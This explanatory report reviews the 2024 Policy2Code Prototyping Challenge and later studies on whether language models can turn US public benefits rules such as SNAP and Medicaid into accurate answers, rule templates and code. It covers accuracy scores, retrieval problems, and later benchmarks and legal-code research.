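# The Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge: testing generative AI on US public benefits rules

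## Why the challenge was held and how it ran

In the Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge, held in the summer of 2024, teams tested whether generative AI could translate the rules of US public benefits programs into computer code and plain language. Two centers at Georgetown University organized it. The Digital Benefits Network, part of the Beeck Center for Social Impact + Innovation, helps governments deliver benefits digitally. The Massive Data Institute, at the university's public policy school, applies computer science and data science to policy questions. Fourteen teams joined, and twelve presented their work at a Demo Day on September 17.

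Much of that work dealt with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and Medicaid. SNAP, formerly called food stamps, helps low-income households buy food, and Medicaid provides health coverage to people with low incomes. States run both programs under federal law and set many of the details, so a family that qualifies in one state may not qualify in another.

### From the manual to the machine

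The U.S. Department of Agriculture sets national SNAP policy, and each state has its own policy manual, published as a website or in PDF form. When applicants asked which text to treat as authoritative, the Digital Benefits Network's *Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge* identified the state manuals as the most reliable source for SNAP.

Before a computer can apply the rules in a PDF policy manual, someone has to decide what each sentence requires and write code that does it. States often hire large vendors for this. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to SNAP, describes inflexible contracts, trade-secret protection that hides how systems work, and few firms able to handle old government computers, which leaves vendors little pressure to compete on performance. Organizations outside government that build online eligibility checkers repeat this work, interpreting the same manuals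 and writing their own code. The Beeck Center (2023) examined this practice in a brief the year before the challenge.

The code matters more to applicants than the manual because the code determines the outcome when the two disagree. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) calls the automated version the "effective" policy, since it is the one most citizens encounter.

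Rules as Code is a proposed remedy. The government itself publishes an official version of its rules in a form that computers can run, so that every system applies them in the same way. In the scheme laid out in the Digital Government Network's *Rules as Code*, the legal text, a plain-language statement of its logic and the code would sit side by side, all three of them official. An invented income limit for a household of three shows the idea:

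| Form | The same rule |
|---|---|
| Manual text | Gross monthly income may not exceed $2,900. This limit does not apply to a household with a member aged 60 or older. |
| Plain logic | If any member is 60 or older, the household passes. If not, it passes when its gross monthly income is $2,900 or less. |
| Code | `passes = oldest_age >= 60 or gross_income <= 2900` |

Even one line leaves room for error. If a programmer types `<` where the rule needs `<=`, the program wrongly rejects a household earning exactly $2,900. If the programmer overlooks the second sentence of the manual, the program wrongly rejects older applicants with higher incomes. When the limit changes, every agency, vendor and nonprofit with its own copy has to notice and update it. Real manuals contain many such provisions, and they interact.

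The drawback of Rules as Code is that it is labor-intensive. Legislative drafters, policy analysts and software developers usually work out the text and the code together by hand. In the Beeck Center's *Ariel Kennan and the Digital Benefits Network create new partnerships and projects*, Kennan, who leads the network, described the purpose of the challenge as finding out whether generative AI could save some of the hours people spend translating rules into code.

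The challenge tested large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate text or code in reply to a prompt. Their training data includes both legal prose and software, so they are natural candidates for turning legal rules into code. But the data may also include last year's income limit or a neighboring state's, and an LLM can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

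Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to reduce that problem. The software splits a set of documents, such as a state's manual, into passages. For each question, it searches for the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to the LLM along with the question. The model can then use the current rule instead of relying on its training data. RAG can still fail if the search misses a passage containing an exception to the rule, or if the model misinterprets a passage that was retrieved.

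### What a wrong rule costs

Because of a bad translation, a family that qualifies can be denied food or health coverage, or paid the wrong amount. SNAP errors can also cost states money under H.R. 1, the budget law passed in 2025, after the challenge ended. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but the law requires a state to pay a share if its payment error rate is 6% or more. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) explains that this rate is the estimated value of overpayments and underpayments together, divided by all benefits paid. The state's share starts at 5% of benefit costs, rises to 10% at an error rate of 8%, and reaches 15% at an error rate of 10%. The national average in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, according to Michigan Public's *States may soon owe millions of dollars for SNAP* (2026). A state with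 that error rate would pay 15%.

Under current law the charge begins on October 1, 2027, with later dates for some states with especially high error rates. On December 6, 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a farm bill that would postpone cost-sharing until fiscal year 2030, which begins in October 2029, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill as of that report. Its supporters hope for a vote before the end of the year, according to MPR News' *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal* (2026).

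Better code would remove only some of these errors. The examples in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) include a caseworker who enters a household's wages incorrectly and an applicant who never mentions a job. Code that applied the rules perfectly would still produce the wrong benefit in both cases.

### The summer of 2024

The organizers asked for experiments on three kinds of translation: from policy to software code, from policy to a plain-language logic model (the middle row of the table above), and from one programming language to another, including code from old eligibility systems. Teams could also propose other uses. Besides SNAP and Medicaid, the eligible programs included unemployment insurance, disability benefits, tax credits, child care and cash assistance.

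The organizers deliberately left the task open-ended. They told applicants to experiment on one part of the problem and report the results, rather than attempt a complete system. They published no scoring rubric, saying only that they wanted varied experiments and teams with a mix of expertise, including some knowledge of government or benefits. This brought in a wide range of ideas, but it also meant that teams worked on different benefits programs with different models and measures of success, so their results cannot show which approach works best.

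The Beeck Center dates the launch to April 2024. A webinar on May 3 explained the program, and applications closed on May 22. The teams then had about three months for their experiments, with monthly meetings planned for June, July and August, of which each team was to attend at least two. Four coaches advised them:

- Harold Moore directed a Beeck Center technology program for cities.
- Michael Ribar worked on social policy and economics at the research company Westat.
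- Andrew Gamino-Cheong was co-founder and technology chief of Trustible, which makes software for AI governance.
- Meg Young studied participatory methods and the effects of algorithms at the research institute Data & Society.

One prospective applicant asked whether the coaches would criticize the potential for social harm or only give technical help. The organizers replied that they were choosing people from several disciplines and were deeply concerned about the tools' civil rights implications.

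That concern shaped the rules. Teams had to work in a sandbox, a test environment separate from the systems that handle real cases, and could not put personal information into their prototypes or documentation. They could use only public policy documents unless they had permission to share internal ones. They had to make all code and documentation public by the end, and Georgetown could use both in its own research. The organizers reasoned that a sandbox lets people see where a tool fails before the failure affects someone's benefits. However, sandbox results are weak evidence of how a tool would perform in a busy benefits office.

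Each member of a presenting team could receive a $500 honorarium if their employer or university allowed it. The prizes included no cash.

The organizers planned for up to ten teams but listed fourteen, from the United States and Canada. They included consultancies, nonprofits, a city government working with a startup, and a few individuals. Nava PBC, a company that builds digital services for government, competed as the Nava Labradors and built a chatbot for people who help others apply for benefits. Two of the fourteen teams did not present at Demo Day. Rule Rangers, from the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust, had wanted to let policy experts set up eligibility rules with little help from engineers, and Truviq had planned to turn government policies into online applications. The Digital Benefits Network's *Policy2Code Demo Day Recap* gives no reason for either absence.

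Demo Day was held at BenCon, the network's annual conference, which drew more than 200 practitioners to Washington, according to the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Hosts Over 800 Benefits Practitioners From 450 Organizations* (2024). The demos were less about turning policy into code than the challenge's name suggests. Ad Hoc's *Using generative AI to transform policy into code* (2024), a contestant's account, notes that many teams had focused on applicants or the people who assist them. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit with open-source software that calculates taxes and benefits, had proposed to have LLMs write code for cash assistance rules but instead presented a feature that explains its existing calculations. The organizers reported some work on translating between programming languages, but none of the twelve project summaries in their recap is mainly about converting an old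 system's code, which state agencies with aging software might have cared about most.

### The organizers as contestants

Georgetown also entered its own team, Hoyas Lex Ad Codex. Its members included the heads of both organizing centers, Kennan and Lisa Singh, who directs the Massive Data Institute. According to the published plan, the coaches and organizers would choose the prizes. The Georgetown team shared the award for experiment design and documentation with Code the Dream, a North Carolina group that also won the community's vote.

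As a matter of prizes this hardly counts. Eleven of the twelve teams took home an award of some kind, PolicyEngine being the exception, and three teams shared the one for policy impact. The overlap matters more for the lessons that the organizers drew from the day, since they were summarizing a field in which they had also competed. They published five:

- Public chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini make many mistakes about benefits and are probably misinforming people who ask about them.
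- Results improve when the LLM works with the relevant policy documents, either through RAG or through fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples.
- They improve again when the LLM also gets a template of the answer it should produce.
- For the near future, the approaches most likely to succeed are those in which people check the output.
- Full automation of the step from policy to code will take much more learning and improvement.

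None of the five lessons comes with a figure, and some rest on more work than others. Several teams built RAG systems, and several reported that the output still needed checking. But only the Georgetown team's summary in the recap mentions tests of the browser versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the warning about public chatbots, the bluntest of the five lessons, appears to come largely from the organizers' own experiments. That warning is also based on the chatbots of 2024. The models that teams used that summer included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, all since replaced by newer generations.

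The organizers noted that most teams had measured accuracy but few had assessed bias, even though the application form had asked every team how it would mitigate bias and harm. A good overall score can hide errors that mostly affect one group. For example, a tool that omitted the age exception in the invented rule above would give the right answer for most households, but nearly all of its mistakes would affect older people. Only a few teams tried automated checks. Most relied on people to validate the results, which limits how many cases a team can examine in one summer.

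### The report on all the teams

The two organizing centers had promised a report in early 2025 that would summarize the challenge, document the findings from the prototypes and recommend next steps for writing and testing eligibility rules. The report published on March 24, 2025, *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, was narrower. According to the Beeck Center's announcement, *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI*, it documents four experiments by Georgetown's own team on SNAP and Medicaid policies from seven states. The team began the experiments during the challenge and kept running and analyzing them until February 2025, months after the other contestants had presented.

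There seems to be no report covering all the teams. The Digital Government Network's list of Rules as Code publications includes the Demo Day recap and the Georgetown report, but no comparison of the prototypes. The evidence on the other eleven presenting teams therefore consists mainly of short summaries, recorded demonstrations and whatever the teams published themselves. For the Georgetown experiments, anyone can inspect the prompts, responses and scoring rubrics.

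There is also no sign of a second round. The same list shows the challenge only once, under past offerings, for summer 2024. In summer 2025 the Digital Benefits Network interviewed officials in seven states about how they build and maintain their eligibility systems, including how they turn policy into code and how they were adapting to H.R. 1.

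## Can chatbots answer benefits questions and summarize the manuals?

Georgetown's own team started with the simplest use of an LLM, asking it who qualifies for benefits. In Experiment 1, the team gave the chatbots no documents. In Experiment 2, it gave one model, GPT-4o, the states' official manuals and used a different set of prompts. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, the work covered twelve programs in seven states: SNAP and Medicaid in California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas; SNAP alone in Alaska; and Medicaid alone in Oklahoma. For variety, the team picked states with governors from both parties, different policy choices, and SNAP manuals that ranged from clear to poor.

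Two people scored the answers on scales from 1 to 5. They could check an answer against a policy document, but neither was an expert in the states' policies, and the team gave no figure for how often the two agreed. The scales are also loose. On accuracy, a 5 means the whole answer is correct, while a 4 means only that more of it is correct than incorrect. An answer that explains the household rules properly but gives the wrong income limit can therefore get a 4, even though the limit may determine whether someone applies.

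### Experiment 1: questions without documents

The team tested the web versions of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and Gemini, running on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both could search the internet. It also tested GPT-4o through its API, which lets software send questions to the model. In that setup, GPT-4o could use only its training data. The questions ranged from broad ones, such as who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas, to narrow ones, such as whether someone in Alaska with a gross monthly income of $1,975 and a net income of $1,760 qualifies for SNAP.

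| System | Current and state-specific | Complete | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on the web (GPT-3.5) | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini on the web (1.5 Flash) | 4.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o through the API | 4.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The three systems performed almost equally well. GPT-4o was a stronger model than GPT-3.5, and web search may have compensated for that, but the team could not check because most answers cited no sources. A few of the ChatGPT answers may also have drawn on earlier questions, because the team had left the memory setting on by mistake.

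The type of question mattered more than the system. When the team asked who is eligible for a program, the answers averaged 2.0 for completeness, the score for a broad answer that lacks details such as specific numbers. Answers to questions about one criterion at a time averaged 3.1. Answers to questions about a particular income scored lowest for being current and state-specific, at 3.8. These questions require a model to find this year's limit for the right state and household size and compare the income with it correctly.

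The team also converted its scores to percentages by dividing them by 5, which makes the chatbots look better than they should because even the worst possible score, a 1, becomes 20%. The 2.0 for completeness becomes 40%, and a 4.1 becomes 82%. On a scale from 0% for the worst score to 100% for the best, calculated as (score − 1) ÷ 4, they would be 25% and 77.5%. Neither method gives the share of answers that were right.

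Readers would need that share to judge the organizers' warning, after Demo Day, that public chatbots have high error rates on benefits, but the averages only narrow it to a wide range. If whole-number scores average 4.1, the share of answers that earned a 5 is between 10% (if all the others got a 4) and 77.5% (if all the others got a 1). So between about a fifth and nine-tenths of the answers contained something wrong, out of date or not specific to the state. Even a fifth is a lot when the subject is food or health coverage, so the warning is fair. The averages also don't show how serious the mistakes were. The team published its individual scores, so anyone could work out the exact share.

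The evidence of omissions is much stronger. Even if everything in an answer is true, leaving out one route to eligibility can turn away someone who would have qualified through that route.

Applicants would have trouble noticing either problem. The Georgetown team found that the models often gave wrong information in a confident tone. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people whose SNAP applications had been rejected at least once and let them try an assistant built on GPT-4o. Participants often preferred either the AI or a human caseworker without clear evidence of how well either performed.

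### Experiment 2: questions with the manual at hand

To give the model the rules through RAG, the team collected the policy documents for each state program and merged them into a single PDF, which software split into chunks. The software then converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. GPT-4o answered each question using the chunks whose numbers were closest to the question's.

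The team ran 19 prompts for each of the twelve programs and got 228 answers. In some prompts it asked for a plain-language summary, and in others for the eligibility logic. In others it described a person, such as an unemployed single father in Georgia, and asked what would determine whether that person qualified.

Average accuracy ranged from 4.16 for California SNAP to a perfect 5.00 for California Medicaid. Average completeness ranged from 1.74 for Georgia SNAP to 3.16 for California SNAP. None of the 19 answers about Michigan SNAP earned a 4 or 5 for completeness.

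High accuracy can be easy to achieve with a vague answer, because it contains little that could be wrong. According to GPT-4o's plain-language summary of Pennsylvania Medicaid, readers "must meet certain financial, non-financial, and resource requirements", but the summary gave no income limit. The raters gave it a 5 for accuracy and a 2 for completeness.

When asked for the eligibility criteria for SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o gave an answer that scored 1 on every measure. Its list included being 53 to 59 years old, living with someone under 18, being fit for employment, volunteering for the state's SNAP Works Program, and already receiving SNAP. These look like conditions from passages about work requirements and the work program, which apply to particular groups of people already in SNAP or applying for it. The search probably retrieved those passages because they discuss who meets certain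 criteria, and GPT-4o presented them as the rules for everyone. A 30-year-old or a retiree who believed the answer would not apply for SNAP. Each item may well have come from the official manual, so a reader who checked the manual could find support for the wrong answer.

GPT-4o failed in a similar way on Georgia Medicaid. When the team asked for a flowchart of the eligibility logic, it described families with a child in an adoption assistance program instead.

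Some of the scores are questionable. GPT-4o summarized Pennsylvania's SNAP policy in response to two slightly different prompts. Both summaries gave an income limit of 130% of the federal poverty guidelines, mentioned work rules for adults without dependents, and left out much of the rest. One scored 1 for both completeness and relevance. The other scored 4 for completeness and 5 for relevance, even though it included the date the state reissued the policy and, as printed, breaks off mid-sentence. The second prompt's 500-word limit might excuse some missing detail, but it hardly explains the gap in relevance scores.

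### Did the manuals help?

The team concluded that pointing an LLM to specific policy documents increases accuracy, with mixed results for relevance and completeness. Averaging the state scores for GPT-4o, the one model that appeared in both experiments, gives this comparison:

| GPT-4o | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP, no manual | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| SNAP, with manual | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
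| Medicaid, no manual | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Medicaid, with manual | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The two experiments are not a fair test of whether the manuals improved the answers. Answers with the manuals scored somewhat higher on accuracy, lower on completeness and much lower on relevance, but the experiments differed in other ways too. Experiment 1, which did not use the manuals, had no separate score for accuracy, so its "correctness" figures combine accuracy with being current and state-specific. The raters also defined completeness differently in the two experiments. The prompts differed as well, and Experiment 2 asked for more summaries of whole programs, which the chatbots had already handled worst. The team did not run the same 19 prompts through GPT-4o without the manuals, which would have isolated the effect of RAG.

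### The condition of the manuals

The documents caused some of the trouble. Georgia published each section of its manuals as a separate PDF. Alaska and Pennsylvania had websites that were easy for a person to browse but hard to download, so the team used software that clicks through pages automatically. Some of California's Medicaid rules existed only as scanned images, which had to be converted to text, and officials had crossed out revoked policies in pen. The Texas Medicaid guide was only 41 pages because the rules on income and resources were on another webpage.

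Length was also a problem, since the documents for five of the twelve programs were more than 1,000 pages long. California's SNAP manual had 1,395 pages, and Michigan put SNAP, Medicaid and a summer food benefit for children into one file. In a document that long, the search has many more chances to pick the wrong passage.

The team advised states to publish each manual as a single PDF with text that software can extract, or better, as plain text or a webpage that gives the whole policy and its effective date. It cited Oklahoma's online rules as a good example. Following this advice would take little effort and would help people as well as machines, but the experiment did not test it. The scores also do not follow the condition of the manuals very closely. The most complete SNAP answers came from California's manual, which was the longest. Oklahoma's Medicaid answers were the second least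 complete of the six Medicaid programs, while Texas's tied for the most complete despite its missing income rules. Perhaps the raters judged completeness against the document GPT-4o received rather than against what an applicant needs to know.

### How newer chatbots do

Newer models do much better on at least some of the same kinds of question. In August and September 2025, Propel, which makes an app for people who receive SNAP, asked 44 models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP. It reported the results in *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*. The answer depends on the state. Thirteen states limit savings, while the other 37 and the District of Columbia set no limit for most applicants. GPT-3.5, the model behind web ChatGPT in Experiment 1, replied that the savings might make the person ineligible, which would have discouraged many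 people who qualified. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash explained the difference between states and named the thirteen.

That test used a single question, and Claude Opus 4.1, one of the tested models, helped Propel analyze the answers. Propel had run a wider set of 25 test cases in April 2025. Its *Building a SNAP LLM eval* reports scores from 48% for GPT-4o mini to 80% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each case counting for four percentage points. State-specific rules still caused errors. Only one of the seven models correctly answered when a California recipient with a certain reporting status has to report a new job.

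The largest of the newer tests is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It has 459 SNAP scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP experts validated a list of criteria for what a good answer to each should contain, and Vals AI publishes results on a random half of the scenarios. As of October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. These percentages are the share of the experts' criteria that the answers met, although Vals AI itself described an earlier top score of 71.7% as the share of questions answered correctly.

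The benchmark tests conversation, which the Georgetown experiments left out. Another AI model plays the client and reveals details, such as the size of a one-time bonus, when the chatbot asks for them. In the June 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.8 met 36.6% of the criteria when it had to answer at once without web search, 60.9% when it could ask follow-up questions, and 68.1% when it could also search. Georgetown asked its chatbots single questions, so the test format may explain some of the low completeness it found. It is hard to tell how much, since follow-up questions raised the same model's score by only about 5 points in the benchmark's first version, from 53.1% to 58.5%. The AI model that grades the answers agreed with human experts on 80.6% of a sample of 124 criteria, so a lead of two or three points means little.

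Models did worst where the answer depended on local office procedures, recent changes in the law or several rules at once. Their answers to questions about income were also below average. In one published example, a client whose case had closed asked how long unspent benefits would stay on a Missouri benefits card. The chatbot correctly described the two methods that federal rules allow, but it could not determine which one Missouri uses because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. It said so and advised the client to plan for the stricter method, which is the one Missouri uses.

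Vals AI argues from such cases that the main limit on accuracy is access to state information, and that better models alone will not raise it. The Missouri example supports the first claim, but the company's own leaderboard counts against the second. The best score rose from about 70% in June to almost 77% in October as new models came out. The most accurate model takes about half an hour and costs $3.95 per question. Cheaper models are not far behind, with MiMo V2.6 Pro scoring 68.94% at 8 cents per question.

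Vals AI concludes that no chatbot is yet reliable enough for SNAP guidance. Whether an applicant should avoid them also depends on the alternative. People find these rules hard too, so an applicant may have no perfectly reliable source. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave difficult multiple-choice questions about California SNAP to benefit navigators, who help people apply. The navigators got 49% right without outside help, and Nava's chatbot scored 85% on the study's questions. These scores cannot be compared with the Vals AI scores because the tests were different.

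All these newer tests cover SNAP. There seems to be no comparable public test for Medicaid more recent than Georgetown's. Some states are nevertheless introducing AI-assisted chatbots to answer Medicaid eligibility questions, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks will give people more questions in 2027.

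## Can a language model turn policy into rules and code?

A prose answer can still be useful if a number is missing, but an eligibility program cannot run without that number. In Experiments 3 and 4, Georgetown's team asked GPT-4o for stricter kinds of output, first a filled-in list of rules and then a working program.

### Experiment 3: filling in a rules template

The team first asked the model to find the rules in the policy documents by itself. The output changed so much with the wording of the prompt that the team instead wrote a rules template that listed the rules a program needs, with blanks for each state's values. One line might read `"certification_period_months": ___`. The certification period is how long a household can receive SNAP before it has to show again that it qualifies.

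The team prepared templates for SNAP and Medicaid, but Digital Government Hub gives results only for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. GPT-4o filled in each template once from its training data alone and once with RAG. For the RAG version, the model first wrote search queries based on the template, and the software used them to find passages in the state's documents. The team then compared the model's values with values people had looked up by hand.

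Without the documents, GPT-4o scored 0% on income limits and asset limits in all three states. It scored 100% on work requirements and on citizenship rules, except in Texas, where it gave the wrong residency requirement for citizenship rules. Results for deductions and certification periods were mixed. With the documents, it scored 100% in all but a few cases, including the certification period in Georgia, deductions in Pennsylvania and the monthly benefit amount in Texas.

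One would expect this pattern from training data, because rules that are the same nationwide appear in many documents in much the same form, while income limits change every October and some differ by state. But the 0% does not show how far off the model was. If the team counted only exact matches, last year's limit and an invented one would score the same.

The Georgia error occurred because the passage about certification periods was missing from the document set and GPT-4o filled in the blank anyway. According to the team, a model using RAG relies heavily on the text it receives and less on its training, so it treats the answer as if it must be somewhere in that text. A wrong value in a filled-in template looks just like the correct values around it, so a reviewer has no particular reason to suspect it.

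The team suggested making the model give a reference for each value. That would have helped in Georgia, where a reviewer who looked up the reference would have found nothing about certification periods. But references need checking too. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a test of AI tools for legal research, included a question on whether states may recover overpaid SNAP benefits by deducting them from a person's unemployment benefits. One answer said that Alaska's law supports this and cited a real section of the state code on recovering improper unemployment payments. None of the provisions it cited authorizes the deduction.

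The team also had difficulty choosing how much text to retrieve. The model had trouble finding the one relevant sentence in a large amount of text, but the search could miss that sentence if it retrieved too little. Some rules were also scattered across several sections of a manual. The team added a second ranking step to put the most relevant passages first, which improved retrieval but required more computing.

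The near-perfect scores with RAG measure something different from the much lower completeness scores in Experiment 2. The model only had to fill in the blanks in a template. The team had already decided which rules to include, choosing those that were common across programs, along with known state variations. If a state has an unusual exception and the template has no blank for it, the model can score 100% even though its output omits the exception. A list of values can also hide how rules depend on each other. For example, the gross income limit may depend on whether anyone in the household is elderly or disabled.

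### Experiment 4: writing the program

SNAP requires many adults to register for work unless an exemption applies. The team asked GPT-4o to write a Python program that determines whether an applicant in Georgia has to register. To keep search errors out of the test, the team gave the model an excerpt from the state manual after checking by hand that it contained all the necessary rules.

The team tried three approaches. The first was a short prompt with few instructions. The second was a detailed prompt with eight steps, such as listing the inputs, handling missing answers and including test cases. In the third, the model summarized the excerpt, then turned the summary into pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program), then translated the pseudocode into Python. The team judged the three programs by reading and running them.

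| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Three-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the needed inputs | Partly | Well | Well |
| Gives correct results | No | Partly | No |
| Covers the rules | Partly | Better | Partly |
| Runs | Yes, but unstable | Yes, more reliably | No |

The program from the short prompt separated exemptions from requirements reasonably well, but its parts were inconsistent with each other. A rule about 16- and 17-year-olds who head a household used a variable named `school_status`, but the program had no question about school for the applicant, so it stopped with an error when it reached that rule.

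The detailed prompt produced the best program. Its variable names were consistent and its logic was more accurate, although it still handled invalid answers poorly. Despite an instruction to store the rules in a separate format that is easy to update, the model wrote thresholds directly into the logic, so someone has to find a threshold in the code when it changes.

The team had expected the chain to do better because each step was smaller. Instead, the steps added errors. Under Georgia's rules, a caretaker is exempt if the person being cared for is incapacitated or is a child under six. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register, without mentioning that caring for a young child could exempt them. The pseudocode then went wrong in the other direction and exempted every caretaker. In simplified form, the difference is:

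| Version | Rule |
|---|---|
| Manual | Exempt if caring for a child under six or an incapacitated person |
| Pseudocode | Exempt if a caretaker |

The Python code followed the pseudocode, so its logic would exempt a parent whose only child is a healthy twelve-year-old. Each step worked from the previous step's output, so the last step could not recover a condition that an earlier one had dropped.

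The chain's program crashed for a different reason. Its logic depended on whether the applicant was the head of the household, but the pseudocode never listed that as an input, so the Python code used a variable that had no value. This error is less dangerous for an agency than the one in the caretaker rule, because a programmer will notice a crash, while the caretaker rule would run without crashing and give the wrong answer.

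The ranking of the three approaches is tentative. The experiment covered one task in one state with one model, and each approach produced a single program. The team also wrote the detailed prompt to fix problems it had seen with the short prompt, so the detailed prompt may have done better partly because it was tuned to this task. The experiment had no test cases written by policy experts, which would have shown how many applicants each program classified correctly.

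The report recommends using an LLM with RAG to generate machine-readable rules, because the team concluded that this can improve the code that follows. This is plausible given how well the template worked, but the experiments didn't test it. The chain in Experiment 4 started from a free-form summary, and the team never asked the model to write the program from a filled-in template.

### Something a policy expert can check

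Two other teams in the challenge also put an intermediate step between the manual and the software, in a form that people could inspect. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, worked on converting policies into Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard that expresses rules as decision tables that a computer can run. The invented income limit used earlier to explain Rules as Code would look like this:

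| Any member 60 or older? | Gross monthly income | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any amount | Passes |
| No | $2,900 or less | Passes |
| No | More than $2,900 | Fails |

A policy analyst who cannot read Python can see whether a table is missing a row. MITRE's team thought agencies might not need AI to produce such tables for new policies, since they could write the tables along with the text, but would need it for the millions of pages each agency already has. The team also studied ways to judge whether an existing policy was in good enough condition to convert.

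Team ImPROMPTu, from the software company Ad Hoc, gave an LLM a benefits policy and had it write the rules in SMEpl, a small language for describing policy whose grammar was included in the prompt. The language is named after the "subject matter experts" who would read the result. According to Ad Hoc, policy experts and engineers often lack a shared understanding of what a system has to do, which makes projects slow and expensive. The team wanted to let the policy experts decide whether the rules were right before engineers built anything.

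The team found that the grammar shaped the model's output but needed further tuning, and that the output still had to go through validators. A check against the grammar can catch only badly formed statements, so the approach depends on experts reading the output carefully to find other errors, such as a well-formed statement that wrongly exempts every caretaker.

BDO Canada, an accounting and consulting firm, used an LLM to check existing systems. Its tool, PolicyPulse, generated a logic model and code directly from the law and compared them with the logic and code already in use. Where the two differ, an analyst can look for a mistake. This is a safer way to use an LLM that translates law unreliably, because a bad translation wastes an analyst's time instead of changing someone's benefits. The tool could still miss an error if the LLM makes the same mistake in interpreting the law as the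 original programmers.

The Digital Benefits Network's recap gives no accuracy figures for any of these three projects.

### What has changed since 2024

Newer models write much better code from legal text. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, had four LLMs write Python functions that decide whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise in a given year. The answer depends on a statute, a decree, tables of revenue ceilings and temporary provisions, much as a SNAP decision depends on several layers of rules. Few responses failed to load as working code. Bae graded the functions in two ways, against a program that Bae had written from the same law and against what the companies stated in their annual reports. The data covered 10,901 cases, each a company in one year. The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got these results:

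| Text given to the model | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with companies' reports |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |

The 98.9% result is far better than the broken programs of Experiment 4, but it mostly measures whether the model read the law as Bae did. Bae's program agreed with the companies' reports in 89.1% of cases, so the model did about as well as Bae. Much of the disagreement with those reports seems to come from missing facts about who owns the companies, and some companies may also have reported their status wrongly.

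Some of it may come from the law itself. One temporary provision has two plausible readings, which give different answers in 189 cases. The companies' reports matched Bae's reading in 130 of those cases and the other reading in 59. Better coding ability will not settle what an ambiguous rule like this means. Bae cites an Australian study in which even legally trained coders produced different versions of the same copyright law unless they first agreed on the key terms.

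Models still need the right documents. Without legal text, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the correct revenue ceiling in only 60% of the cases Bae compared, which is not good enough for a benefits system. That is better than GPT-4o's 0% on SNAP income limits, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. The documents must also be the version in force on the date of the decision. Bae describes a benchmark of French tax law in which ordinary RAG never retrieved the correct version.

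The lesson about templates has held up well. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to generate decision models from Dutch environmental law and compared them with 95 models that the Dutch government uses to tell people whether they need a permit or have to notify the authorities. One of the government's models determines whether someone planning a wind turbine must give notice, based on four facts, including whether the rotor is more than two meters across.

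Telling GPT-5.1 which inputs and outputs to include made the structure of the model it produced 37% to 54% more similar to the government's version. Labeling the actors and actions in the legal text helped much less. These results support Georgetown's finding that people should define the fields before an LLM fills them in.

The generated models still performed poorly, giving the same answer as the government's models in 51% to 53% of test scenarios on average. Nearly half of the government's models have a yes-or-no output, which random guessing would match about half the time. Generated models with a structure similar to the government's did not always give the same answers, so a reviewer cannot approve a decision model just because it looks right.

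Graus may have lowered the scores by turning off GPT-5.1's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models were better than others at translating tax statutes and cases into formal logic. But when the researchers supplied correct translations of the statutes and of similar cases, the models without reasoning did better. This supports Rules as Code, because an agency could have experts check the official rules once and then use simpler models to apply them to individual cases.

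Of the newer studies, the closest to the challenge deals with SNAP in California. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used OpenAI's o1 to translate the state's rules into logical statements, each with a citation. They then checked the reasons counties gave for their decisions with a solver, software that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together. This resembles PolicyPulse, except that it checks the explanation of a decision instead of the code behind it.

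In one of the 50 cases, a county had ended benefits for a person living alone because their gross income of $2,678.41 was above the limit of $2,082. The solver accepted that explanation. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction. Its accuracy across the test was 97.7%.

That was a fairly easy test, because a letter saying that someone qualifies because they earn too much is obviously wrong. Real errors are often subtler, such as counting income that the rules exclude. The system was also weaker at identifying the rule at fault. It scored 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income, where 1 means that it named all the right provisions and no others.

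### Coding agents

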